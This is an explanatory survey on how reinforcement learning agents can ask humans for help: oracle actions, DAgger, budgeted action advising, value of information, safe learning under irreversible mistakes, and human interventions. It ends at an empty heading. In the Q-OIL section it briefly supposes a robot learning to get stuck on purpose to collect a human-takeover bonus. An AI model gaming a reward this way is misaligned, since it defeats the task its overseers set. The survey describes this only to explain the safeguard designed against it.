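# What should a reinforcement learning agent ask a human: which action to take, or what it needs to know?

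## Background: how a learning agent can ask a person for help

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the textbook form the agent works alone, but since at least 2007 researchers have also studied agents that can ask a person for help during a task. Depending on the design, the agent may ask for the right action, a description of what it has just done, a nearer target, a fact about its surroundings, or the answer to a question that it words itself. The choice affects how much work the person has to do and how well the agent ends up acting. *Question Asking as Program Generation* (2017), a study of how people compose questions, noted that learning machines mostly requested labels (the correct answer for a single case), while people ask far richer questions. Researchers have not settled which kind of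 help is better, or when. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, lists this among the field's open questions and expects the answer to depend on the helper's abilities, the difficulty of the task and the learning algorithm.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

In a small example game, one of four closed boxes (red, blue, green and yellow) holds Mary's toy. The agent earns a reward of 1 for opening the right box and nothing for opening a wrong one. Either way, the episode (a single run of the game) ends, and the toy moves to a random box before the next episode. The game simplifies a task with two suitcases from *Asking for Knowledge* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022).

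The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as where the agent stands and which box holds the toy. The *actions* are what the agent can do, such as stepping, turning and opening. The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after acting. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. The agent learns by adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the policy earns more reward. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the aim as maximizing total reward over the long run, so an agent may do well to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. The usual formula for the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Taylor points out that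 someone must define the actions, the state and the reward before any agent can learn, so even an agent that learns on its own starts with human help.

In the box game the agent sees four lids but not the toy, so it cannot see the whole state. Researchers call such problems partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. In a POMDP the agent receives only observations that depend on the true state, and it must act on those it has collected so far. One standard method, which Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022) use in *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions*, is to maintain a *belief*, a probability for every possible state, and update it with each new observation. At the start of an episode the belief is ¼ for each box, and nothing visible from outside changes it, so the agent succeeds 25% of the time. Practice does not help, because the toy is equally likely to be in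 any of the four boxes in every episode.

Imitation learning replaces the reward with actions supplied by an expert, and the agent adjusts its weights until its choices match them. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the agent copies recorded runs of the expert. In another, DAgger, the agent acts first, and the expert then names the right action for each situation the agent reached. Nguyen's doctoral dissertation, *Enriching Communication Between Humans and AI Agents* (2022), compares reinforcement and imitation learning by what they require of the teacher. A reward is a number, which most people find natural to give, but it provides little guidance, so in theory the agent needs more rounds of interaction. An action provides more guidance, but the teacher must first master the actions the agent can take, and training people to control a robot, for instance, can be expensive.

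### How asking enters the decision process

To let the agent ask for help, designers expand the decision process's actions and observations. A *query* here is any request for help, and the *oracle* is the source that answers it. The action set becomes the union of physical actions and query actions, A = A_phys ∪ A_query. One part of the observation shows the surroundings, and a new part holds the reply to the last query, or nothing if the agent made none. In the box game, the agent might make a query on the first step, see the reply "blue box" on the second, and then walk to the blue box and open it.

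Liu and colleagues use this formulation, but the idea is older. In *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2007) studied an extreme case in which the agent receives no observations from the world. At every step it must either act or take a fixed penalty to consult an oracle, either a person or a very accurate sensor, that reveals the exact state. In *Just Ask* (Chi, Eric and colleagues, 2019), a simulated robot follows written directions through a house and has one extra action, *ask*. When it asks, it stays where it is, loses some reward, and receives the correct next move. *HARPS* (2021) combined a robot's movements with queries to a person who watches camera feeds and answers with sketches and spatial cues such as "near" or "north".

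A query is formally just another action, so an ordinary learning algorithm can in principle learn when to make one. This is hard in practice because a query brings no reward by itself, and it leads to reward only once the agent has also learned to use the answer.

What goes into the set of query actions is up to the designer. For the box game, the five designs come out as follows.

| What the agent may request | The query | The answer |
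|---|---|---|
| Oracle action | What should I do now? | Open the blue box. |
| Activity description | What did I just do? | You opened the red box. |
| Subgoal | Give me a nearer target. | Go and stand by the blue box. |
| Scene information | Tell me about my goal. | The toy is in the blue box. |
| Natural-language information request | Which box holds Mary's toy? | The blue one. |

The activity description comes too late to help in the current episode, since the agent has already opened a box. It helps in later episodes, once the agent has connected the words "open the red box" with the movements that do it. In Nguyen's example, a person asks a robot for a mug, gets a spoon, and describes what the robot did as "bring a spoon". Scene information and the natural-language request give the agent the same fact in this game, but a designer wrote the scene-information question in advance, whereas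 an agent that words its own questions can ask about things that are not on any menu.

### When a query is worth making

Asking has a price, in the person's time if nothing else. Designers represent it either as a *query budget*, which caps the number of queries, or as a *query cost*, which subtracts from the agent's reward each time it asks. Where there is a cost, decision theory supplies a rule for when to ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace it to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. Let b be the agent's present belief and V(b) the expected reward of the best action under that belief. For a candidate question q, list the possible answers y, the probability of each, and the belief b′ that the agent would hold after hearing it. The net value of the question is then

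Σ p(y | q, b) · V(b′) − V(b) − c

that is, the expected value after the answer, minus the value now, minus the query cost c. The agent should ask only if the result is above zero.

In the box game V(b) is 0.25. An answer that names the right box raises it to 1, a gain of 0.75, so the query is worth making if the penalty for asking is below 0.75. If the toy were worth 10, the threshold would be 7.5. Dong and colleagues varied the stakes in their tests, with a payoff of 1 for guessing an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. A question about the colour of the carpet is worth nothing, however small the penalty for asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the general result: an answer cannot have positive information value if it does not change the belief, the value of any later choice, or what the agent has permission to do.

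Suppose the oracle can answer only yes or no. Asking "Is it in the red or the blue box?" leaves two candidates and raises the chance of success to 0.5. Asking "Is it in the red box?" raises it by the same amount. A quarter of the time the answer is yes and success is certain, and otherwise three boxes remain, so the chance of success is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = 0.5. Many systems choose the question that removes the most uncertainty, which here is the red-or-blue question, at 1 bit of information against about 0.81. That choice has no advantage if the agent must open a box straight afterwards, but it is better if the agent may ask twice. A second question after "red or blue?" finds the toy for certain, while a second question after "red?" raises the chance of success only to 0.75.

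The same example shows a weakness in how people usually compute the rule. Dong and colleagues look only one question ahead. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the idea to an agent that incurs a penalty for observing its own rewards, and notes that the greedy estimate it uses ignores any further information gathering. Suppose each yes-or-no question carries a penalty of 0.3. The first question raises the expected reward by only 0.25, so an agent that looks one question ahead guesses instead, for an expected reward of 0.25. With two questions it would find the toy every time, for a net reward of 0.4 after penalties of 0.6.

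An agent can sometimes get information by acting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the value of asking with the value of acting at once and letting the user correct the result. It assigns separate penalties to the question, the answer and the correction. In the box game, a correction would come too late. If opening a wrong box caused only a moment's delay, opening one and waiting for a correction could be better than asking.

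A reinforcement learning agent does not need to do this arithmetic. In *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2021) set a constant penalty for each type of request and let the agent learn by trial and error how much each type helped in a given situation. An observer can still use the rule to judge whether such an agent has learned to ask too often or too rarely.

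### An answer as a label, an answer as an input

An agent can use a person's answer as a *label* or as an *input*. The learning algorithm treats a label as a training example, changing the policy's weights so that the policy will make the recommended choice in similar situations. With an input, the policy reads the answer together with the rest of the observation and acts accordingly, without any change to its weights.

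If the agent uses answers as training labels, the person may not have to answer the same question twice. *CueLearner* (2025) calls the direct use of human input for single decisions inefficient and favours training an auxiliary policy that imitates the teacher and can then handle new states without supervision. This works if the right action depends on something the agent can observe, but in the box game the agent cannot see where the toy is. Used as a label, "Open the blue box" pushes the weights towards blue, though the toy will probably be elsewhere in the next episode. Over many episodes the labels average out to a policy that opens each box equally often and succeeds 25% of the time. This is a small example of the imitation gap, the loss from copying an expert whose actions depend on information the agent cannot see. If the agent instead takes the sentence as an input, it opens the blue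 box and finds the toy in that episode.

Nguyen argues that changing the policy's input is also better than retraining when a person wants a different action immediately, because retraining may take many rounds of interaction to change the agent's behaviour. In the framework of Nguyen and colleagues, people therefore answer by describing the current place or the goal, in any form the policy can process. They contrast this with earlier methods that limited people to giving rewards or actions.

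An agent can also treat a suggested action as evidence about the state. Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent works out which states would lead a sensible adviser to make that suggestion, and shifts its belief towards them. In one version, it assumes that the adviser recommends the best action a fraction τ of the time and otherwise picks at random among the rest. With τ at 0.9, and counting only the four box-opening actions, the suggestion "open the blue box" raises the belief in blue from 0.25 to 0.9. The agent can still weigh the suggestion against its own observations, so a bad suggestion does less damage. In simulations on two standard POMDP problems, this agent did better than one that simply obeyed, and it used fewer suggestions. Chi and colleagues use the oracle's reply to guide the robot immediately, and later use the record of the interaction as training data.

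### Asking during training and asking afterwards

An agent makes *training-time queries* while it is still learning its policy, and *execution-time queries* while a finished policy does its task. Help during training takes a person's time up front, and its benefit depends on how long the agent will go on using what it learned. The algorithm in *Active Reinforcement Learning* therefore considers how many episodes remain when it decides how often to query. Help at execution time keeps taking a person's time for as long as the agent is in service.

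In many studies, the agent learns during training when to ask and what to ask, and it keeps asking after training. *Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023), for example, freezes the weights of a trained navigation policy and trains only a second policy that decides when to call in a human operator. Nguyen and colleagues assume an assistant who is always present and knows the agent's true state, its goal and the best policy. The success rates of such systems measure the agent and its helper together, so they reveal little about how the agent would perform alone. In the box game, the agent has to keep asking because the shuffling makes every answer obsolete by the next episode. If the toy were always in the blue box, the agent could learn this from one answer used as a label and would not need to ask again.

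### Who answers

In most of these experiments, the oracle that answers the agent is a program with access to hidden facts, not a person. Liu and colleagues use a table of stored facts that returns the matching entry, or "I don't know" if there is none. *Learning When to Ask for Help* uses a shortest-path planner in place of the human expert, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a language model in place of the user. Programs are more practical. Nguyen describes experiments with people as expensive, hard to reproduce, and risky when the agents are half-finished. Training can also take far too long for a volunteer to answer throughout. The agents in *Asking for Knowledge* trained for 20 to 50 million steps in its grid world.

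A simulated oracle is a reasonable first test of whether a given kind of answer helps the agent, but a poor test of how much effort the answer takes a person. A program produces an optimal action, a fact or a full sentence of description with equally little computation, while a person may have to study the scene, learn the robot's commands or plan a route before answering. The researchers choose the penalty for each query in such experiments, so fewer queries mean less work only if the queries are about equally hard to answer. *CueLearner*, for instance, claims to reduce trainers' effort because they only have to indicate how to improve on the agent's action, not work out the best one, and a count of queries would not measure that reduction.

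Chi and colleagues acknowledge that real users also make mistakes when they give step-by-step directions through a complicated building. They simulate this by having the oracle name a wrong move with a fixed probability. The wrong move usually points in nearly the right direction.

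## Asking which action to take

An oracle action, an answer that names the move an expert would make in the agent's place, is the most direct help an agent can get. A policy already produces actions, so the agent can carry out "turn left" at once, without interpreting it, and also keep it as a training label. An agent told "the toy is in the blue box" must already know how to reach the box and open it. An oracle action can also spare the agent from having to learn about an irreversible mistake by making it. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) favours action advice because the teacher and student need only share a set of actions, and may use different learning algorithms and represent the world differently.

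All of this assumes the agent can see whatever the right action depends on, but in the game with the shuffled boxes it could not.

### DAgger: labels for the agent's own mistakes

Behaviour cloning has a weakness that grows with the length of the task. Suppose the agent picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert usually meets. A mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where the recordings don't show what to do, and in the worst case it then goes wrong on every remaining step. Over T steps, it has T chances to make the first mistake and up to T steps on which to go wrong afterwards, so it can make up to T²ε more mistakes than the expert, rather than the Tε or so one would hope for. If ε is 0.001, that is up to 10 over 100 steps and up to 40 over 200. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction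 to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that this bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the number of extra mistakes does grow with the square of T.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the labels that cloning lacks.

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm trains a first policy to copy the recorded actions.
2. The agent performs the task with that policy, mistakes included.
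3. The expert names the right action for every state the agent visited.
4. The algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

In a variant, the expert controls the agent for a fraction of the steps in the early rounds, because a poor first policy might otherwise keep the agent in situations that a better policy would never reach.

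With enough rounds, one of the policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

where J is the total cost over the task, π* is the expert, and ε is now the error rate in the states that the learned policies themselves reach. The remaining term, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u at 1 and ε at 0.001, the middle term is 0.1 over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200, so it doubles when the task doubles in length. The required number of rounds also grows roughly in proportion to uT.

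The advantage depends on u. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound is linear in T. If the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic, as it is for cloning.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert steering by joystick. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Cloning did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were much alike and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of training, DAgger's policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle, because the planner always jumped from further back and its recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger's player met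 those situations in training, received the planner's labels for them and learned to get free. It travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

DAgger used many labels in both games. The kart game took about 1,000 per round, or about 15,000 before the kart stopped falling off the track, and the Mario planner supplied 100,000. DAgger requests a label for every state the agent visits, including those it already handles well.

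### Advice on a budget

Torrey and Taylor asked how much a teacher could achieve with far fewer answers. Their teacher was a trained reinforcement learning agent that could advise a beginner only a fixed number of times. The student learned from its own rewards throughout and treated each piece of advice as lucky exploration. In a version of Pac-Man, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, while the student played up to 1,000 games. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, the limit was 100.

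In this early form of action advising the teacher, not the student, chose the moments. The simplest rule, early advising, spends the whole budget on the first states the student meets. Importance advising saves it for states where the choice matters. The teacher measures this with its Q-function, Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

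In an empty corridor of the Pac-Man maze, the best and worst moves might be worth 2,000 and 1,990 points, and the difference gives the state an importance of 10. Beside a ghost, they might be worth 2,000 and 1,600, for an importance of 400. Under mistake correcting, the student announces its move in advance, and the teacher gives advice only if the state is important and the move is wrong. Under predictive advising, the teacher instead guesses the move from the student's earlier behaviour.

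Mistake correcting did best, and predictive advising came close in several of the Pac-Man tests. Its guesses were right 79 to 86% of the time when teacher and student perceived the game alike. Early advising greatly helped students that perceived the game through 16 simple features, whose scores level off at about 2,600 points. It made no significant difference to students with 7 carefully engineered features, which reach about 3,800. These stronger students benefited from the same 1,000 pieces of advice only when the teacher chose more carefully when to give it. Weaker teachers could also help stronger students, who then outperformed them.

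These results are about the speed of learning. Torrey and Taylor did not expect advice to raise the level a student finally reaches, and they compared areas under learning curves. They also tried ten importance thresholds for each pairing and reported the best, which a teacher with only one student could not do. A human teacher also has no Q-function to consult, though a good player probably has a fair sense of which moments are dangerous.

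### When the student chooses the moment

Later researchers often let the student decide when to ask. The student's value estimates are still poor, so it cannot judge which states are important as well as its teacher can. Its rules for when to ask therefore rely on some sign of what it does not yet know.

Asking early needs no such sign, and it is hard to beat when the budget is small. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that good early experience, including some rewards, makes a neural network's learning targets more stable for the rest of training. These targets move because the network computes each value estimate partly from its other estimates. Asking at random moments spreads the budget over all of training and serves mostly as a baseline.

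Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, have the student ask for advice in states where it is uncertain which action is best. Their method, RCMP, estimates this uncertainty with minor changes to a standard value-learning network. In a grid world and the Atari game Pong, it did better than importance advising, advice in random states and no advice.

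However, uncertainty about which action to take can lead an agent to ask needlessly. A common way to measure this uncertainty is to train several copies of the policy and see how much they disagree. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, argue that copies can disagree for reasons that more answers won't remove. If going left or right round a table is equally good, some copies will go left and others right however many answers the agent has received, so it will keep asking.

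Rules based on novelty instead measure how unfamiliar the state is. In small problems, the student can count how often it has visited each state. *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) describes how researchers replaced these counts in larger problems with Random Network Distillation, which fixes one network at random weights and trains another to predict its output on the states the student has seen. The prediction error is small for familiar states and large for new ones, so it serves as a novelty score. Noise in the observations can keep the error high even in familiar states.

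Two states may look similar when compared using the teacher's features but different when compared using the student's, or the reverse. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the features of a student that is still learning contain too many errors for judging similarity, while the teacher's are not adapted to the student. They train a separate proxy model to judge similarity, and their agents learned faster than agents using earlier rules based on either the student's or the teacher's features.

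### Asking where the labels are thin

Firouzkouhi and colleagues return to imitation learning and ask only where the labelled data are sparse. Their method, CRSAIL, works like this:

1. Clone the expert from a starting set of labelled states.
2. Run the clone for some episodes without asking anything. For each state it visits, measure the distance to the fifth-nearest labelled state.
3. Pick a fraction α and set a threshold R so that about that fraction of the distances lie above it.
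4. Run a full episode with the current policy. Afterwards, request the expert's action for every visited state whose distance exceeds R.
5. Add the labels, retrain, and repeat from step 4 with the same R.

The researchers set α at 0.93 or 0.95, so at first nearly every state qualifies for a question. The rate then falls, because each answer also covers nearby states and the improving policy spends more time in states that the labels already cover. Recalibrating R during training would keep the rate constant, so the researchers calibrate it only once. They set R with a method from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics, which would guarantee the query rate if future states resembled the calibration states. Training changes the policy and therefore the states, so they treat the guarantee as an idealized reference.

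The experiments compared CRSAIL with DAgger and two DAgger variants designed to make fewer queries, on three simulated control tasks. EnsembleDAgger queries the expert when several copies of the policy disagree, and ThriftyDAgger adds an estimate of safety. Each table cell gives the number of queries as a percentage of DAgger's, then the best reward as a percentage of the expert's. The reward can exceed 100% because the experts were imperfect.

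| Method | Balancing a double pendulum | Pushing an object with an arm | Hopping on one leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 100% / 108.9% | 100% / 103.8% | 100% / 107.2% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 10.0% / 104.5% | 54.2% / 104.5% | 86.2% / 112.1% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.8% / 104.2% | 64.5% / 97.4% | 27.6% / 98.4% |
| CRSAIL | 3.4% / 107.6% | 28.3% / 103.5% | 36.7% / 102.2% |

On the pendulum and the arm, CRSAIL made far fewer queries with little or no loss of reward, but on the hopping leg ThriftyDAgger made fewer. The hopping expert usually fell after a few hops, so the labelled data mixed good runs with failures, and closeness to a labelled state was less informative.

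The percentages leave out the 1,000 to 20,000 labelled states that each run started with. In the arm task with the smallest starting set, CRSAIL made 708 queries and DAgger made 2,000, a reduction of 65%. With the starting set included, the totals are 1,708 and 3,000, a reduction of 43%. The experts answering the queries were programs, not humans.

### Making one answer go further

An imitation learner keeps its labels and trains on them again in every round. A reinforcement learning student of the kind Torrey and Taylor studied instead follows the advice once, makes a small adjustment to its value estimates, and may well choose differently the next time it is in the same state. Torrey and Taylor found that the starting values of these estimates also mattered. If they were too high, the student put off repeating the advised actions while it tried everything it had not yet tried, so Torrey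 and Taylor started the estimates low.

Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, note that a student agent may learn very little from taking an advised action once in a noisy environment, where a good action can turn out badly by chance. At each step, their student explores on its own, asks for advice, or repeats advice it received earlier. They tried three methods for making that choice, and all three did significantly better than existing advising methods that don't reuse advice.

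A student can reuse stored advice directly when it returns to the same state. In larger problems, it needs a model that imitates the teacher and can supply advice in similar states. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) notes that such a model keeps the student from using its advice budget on states it has already asked about, and that designers can combine it with almost any rule for when to ask. But the model may be wrong in states unlike any the teacher has seen, and the student would then follow bad advice with no teacher to correct it. A rule for when to trust the model is therefore much the same as a rule for when to ask.

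### Putting a price on each question

A designer who sets a budget of 1,000 queries may not know whether the last hundred answers will be worth having. With a query cost, the designer doesn't have to fix the number of queries in advance. In *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Waterloo thesis, Vandenhof (2020) lets the agent query a teacher in any state for a fixed cost. The agent can then use what it knows, try something new, or ask.

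Suppose a robot at a junction knows that the left corridor gives a reward of 6. The right corridor is equally likely to give 10 or 0, so its expected reward is 5. If the robot will pass this way only once, it should go left without help. A teacher who names the better corridor would send it right half the time, for 10, and left otherwise, for 6, an average of 8. The answer therefore raises the expected reward by 2, and the robot should ask if asking reduces its reward by less than that.

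If the robot will pass the junction many times, it can also learn which corridor to take by trying the right one once. That trip yields 5 on average. Asking provides the same information and yields 8 on the first trip, minus the penalty for asking. The robot should therefore ask if the penalty is below 3 and explore if it is higher.

Vandenhof's algorithm, VOE/Q, makes this kind of comparison using value estimates from a neural network, and it adjusts to the size of the penalty for asking. It outperformed the baselines in a maze and in the Atari game Freeway. An agent with access to the teacher also collected more total reward than standard reinforcement learning alone. Even without a teacher, the algorithm explored more efficiently than many existing strategies, so some of the gain comes from better exploration rather than from the teacher's answers.

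At the junction, this reasoning holds only if a bad corridor means nothing worse than one poor trip. If the right-hand corridor might end in a stairwell, the robot cannot find the answer by exploring, however many poor trips it could tolerate.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study that case mathematically. At each of T time steps, the agent sees its situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who says what action they would take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on all T steps. The agent never observes the probabilities, since in life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe on all T steps minus its own. The researchers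 want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows.

In general, an agent cannot both ask few questions and reliably avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of time steps, T, then in the worst case the regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't infer the correct action in one section from an answer in another. It has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

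Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn where mistakes are harmless. And advice must carry over between similar situations, a property that they name *local generalization* (the impossible case has this too, so it is not enough alone). In symbols,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

where m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and L is a constant. If the agent is in state s and uses the advice it received in s′, the safety it gives up is at most L times the distance between the two.

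At each step, the agent predicts what the mentor would do and looks for the nearest earlier state in which the mentor recommended that action. If that state is close enough to the current one, the agent takes the action, because any mistake would then be small. Otherwise it asks the mentor and obeys. It also asks at random now and then to improve its predictions, which keeps mistakes rare.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that must also earn reward. Here regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state, so an agent that falls into a pit on the first step is charged for every step it spends there. Both the regret and the number of queries grow at most in proportion to

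T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state, and the formula leaves out logarithms and constants. As far as the researchers know, this is the first such guarantee for unlimited state spaces where some mistakes are permanent. The mentor need not be perfect, but the agent is only sure to do about as well as the mentor.

The exponent is below 1, so the agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but how soon depends on n. Over a million steps, the formula gives about 32,000 queries (3% of the steps) when n is 1, about 534,000 (53%) when n is 10, and about 930,000 (93%) when n is 100. A camera image has thousands of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of distance between states, which amounts to a perfect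 detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of recorded data would considerably reduce the number of queries.

CRSAIL, which currently runs on simulated robots, also asks about states that are far from the nearest labeled ones. It asks after the episode ends, which is convenient for the expert but too late to prevent an accident during that episode. An oracle action protects the agent only if someone provides it before the agent moves.

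### When the person decides to step in

In much current work on real robots, a person watches and takes the controls when the robot seems to need it, without waiting for the robot to ask. The corrections are still oracle actions, but the person decides when to intervene, so the robot needs no rule for asking.

Researchers disagree about what a robot should learn when a person takes over. HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger, trains the robot to copy the person's movements. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) derives the reward from the person's decision to step in, so the robot learns to avoid whatever it was doing just before. This method therefore needs neither an optimal expert nor a separate reward for the task, but the robot must practise under supervision, with whatever risk that brings. HIL-SERL, introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement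 Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), stores demonstrations and takeovers alongside the robot's own experience and uses reinforcement learning on the task's reward to determine which actions were good.

These choices depend on how people behave when they supervise a robot. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight participants supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. Participants took over when the robot had made no progress for a while. Its moves were about equally good whether or not someone was about to intervene, although many earlier simulations assumed that a person steps in when the robot makes a bad move. The participants' corrections were worse than the moves of a fully trained policy, and worse than the demonstrations people gave when they did the whole task themselves. The corrections often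 belonged to a different solution from the robot's, such as gripping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grip it from the right.

The researchers then built a simulated person who tends to step in when progress over the last k steps falls below a threshold. They used it to rank six learning algorithms, and the ranking exactly matched the one from real people. Simulated people who reacted to single bad moves, or at random, produced rankings that matched less well. Much of the evidence on oracle actions comes from programs that answer correctly at the first error, so small differences between methods tested only with such programs may not hold with real people.

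Their own algorithm, also named Q-OIL, treats takeovers as hints about where to explore. It adds a bonus b to the reward for every step under human control. With one estimate of value this would backfire. The bonus would leak into the value of the states just before a takeover, and the robot would learn to get stuck so that someone would rescue it. The algorithm therefore trains two estimates towards different targets:

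- task estimate: r + γQ_task(s′, a′)
- optimistic estimate: r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′), with b at zero unless a person is in control

The policy follows the optimistic estimate, but both estimates use the task estimate to value future steps, so the bonus doesn't spread beyond the steps where the person was steering. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus matters less and the robot returns to maximizing the task reward. A further term weakly pulls the policy towards the person's actions.

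On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL reached success rates 10 to 50% higher than the other methods with almost 30% less human effort. Teegavarapu and colleagues also used it to improve a large pretrained robot model on two tasks that need two arms. The improved model put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 trials, while the best competing method never succeeded. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of 10 trials, compared with 30% for the best competing method. The samples are small, and a single person supervised the three tasks on the real arm. HIL-SERL failed to learn within the short training budget of these comparisons, though Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge its strong results on real robots elsewhere.

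### What the answer demands of the teacher

Nguyen objects to imitation learning because the teacher must first master the agent's actions. This objection applies to oracle actions in general, but its seriousness is often easy to miss in experiments that use programs as experts. In CRSAIL's pushing task, each answer consists of seven numbers, one for each joint of the arm. A person could see that the arm should go round the object and push from behind without knowing what the seven numbers should be.

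Even if the direction-following robot in *Just Ask* phrased its request as a sentence, the only reply it could use would be a single move from its own list. It cannot ask which of two doors the directions meant, so the person has to work that out and then choose the matching move. This is manageable when the moves are "forward" and "turn left", as they roughly are for a robot in a corridor.

For robots that are harder to control, the best solution is a device that lets a person take over. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, trains a robot arm on five real tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects. It starts with 20 demonstrations per task, then uses corrections that a person makes with a SpaceMouse, a knob that the person pushes and twists in the direction the arm should go. The person only has to decide where the hand should be, and software moves the joints. But the device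 works only in real time, so someone has to watch the robot even when nothing is going wrong. A person also could not use it to give CRSAIL its labels after the episode, when the arm is no longer moving.

The other standing objection is that each label covers only one state. "Turn left" may be wrong two steps later, whereas a fact such as the toy's location stays useful until the toy moves. The usual answer is that the policy can generalize from its labels, and the results support this up to a point. On the pushing task, a few hundred labels beyond the starting set were enough for a policy that has to handle a continuous range of positions. Reusing advice also lets one label serve more than one state, and a person at a joystick produces a stream of labels instead of one at a time (the kart's steering updated five times a second). But both generalization and reuse rely on the next state resembling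 one already labelled, and the bounds of Plaut and colleagues show how quickly that stops being true as the description of a state gets longer.

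## Asking for descriptions of actions

A person who can't work out seven joint settings for a robot arm can still say in words what the arm did or what it should do next. The agent can ask "What did I just do?" and get an activity description, such as "you pushed the block past the target". It can also ask "What should I do?" and get an instruction, such as "go round the table". The agent then has to connect the person's words with movements.

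An activity description requires less of the teacher than an instruction, because someone can recognize what the agent did without knowing how to do the task. It also gives the agent less information, since hearing "you walked to the bedroom" doesn't teach it how to get to the kitchen.

### Learning from failed attempts

Nguyen, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Learning from Activity Description*, designed a training protocol, ILIAD, in which descriptions are the only feedback. In each episode:

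1. The agent receives a request in words, such as "turn right, walk to the kitchen".
2. It carries out a sequence of actions, its *execution* of the request.
3. The teacher describes the execution in the same language that people use for requests.
4. The agent updates its policy.

The agent never receives a reward or a correct action, but it can learn by treating the description of its actions as a request that it has just fulfilled.

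Suppose the agent responds to the kitchen request by turning right, moving forward three times and stopping in a bedroom. The teacher says, "Turn right, walk to the bedroom." The agent has failed to reach the kitchen, but its actions correctly demonstrate how to follow the teacher's sentence. It adjusts its weights to make those actions more likely when it reads that sentence in the same place. This adjustment doesn't use the original request.

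The agent has already learned "turn right" and "walk to", which are part of the request "turn right, walk to the kitchen". In a later episode, it may wander into the kitchen and receive the description "go to the kitchen". If its network can recombine what it has learned, it can then carry out the request, although nobody has shown it how.

The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method in which an agent relabels a failed attempt with the goal it actually reached. Agents using this method can also compute a reward for any goal, while an ILIAD agent has only the sentences.

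The method works only if the teacher describes something the agent controlled. If the teacher in the box game says "you found Mary's toy" whenever the agent happens to find it, the agent learns to respond to a request for the toy by opening boxes that held it in the past, which is no better than guessing.

### The ADEL algorithm

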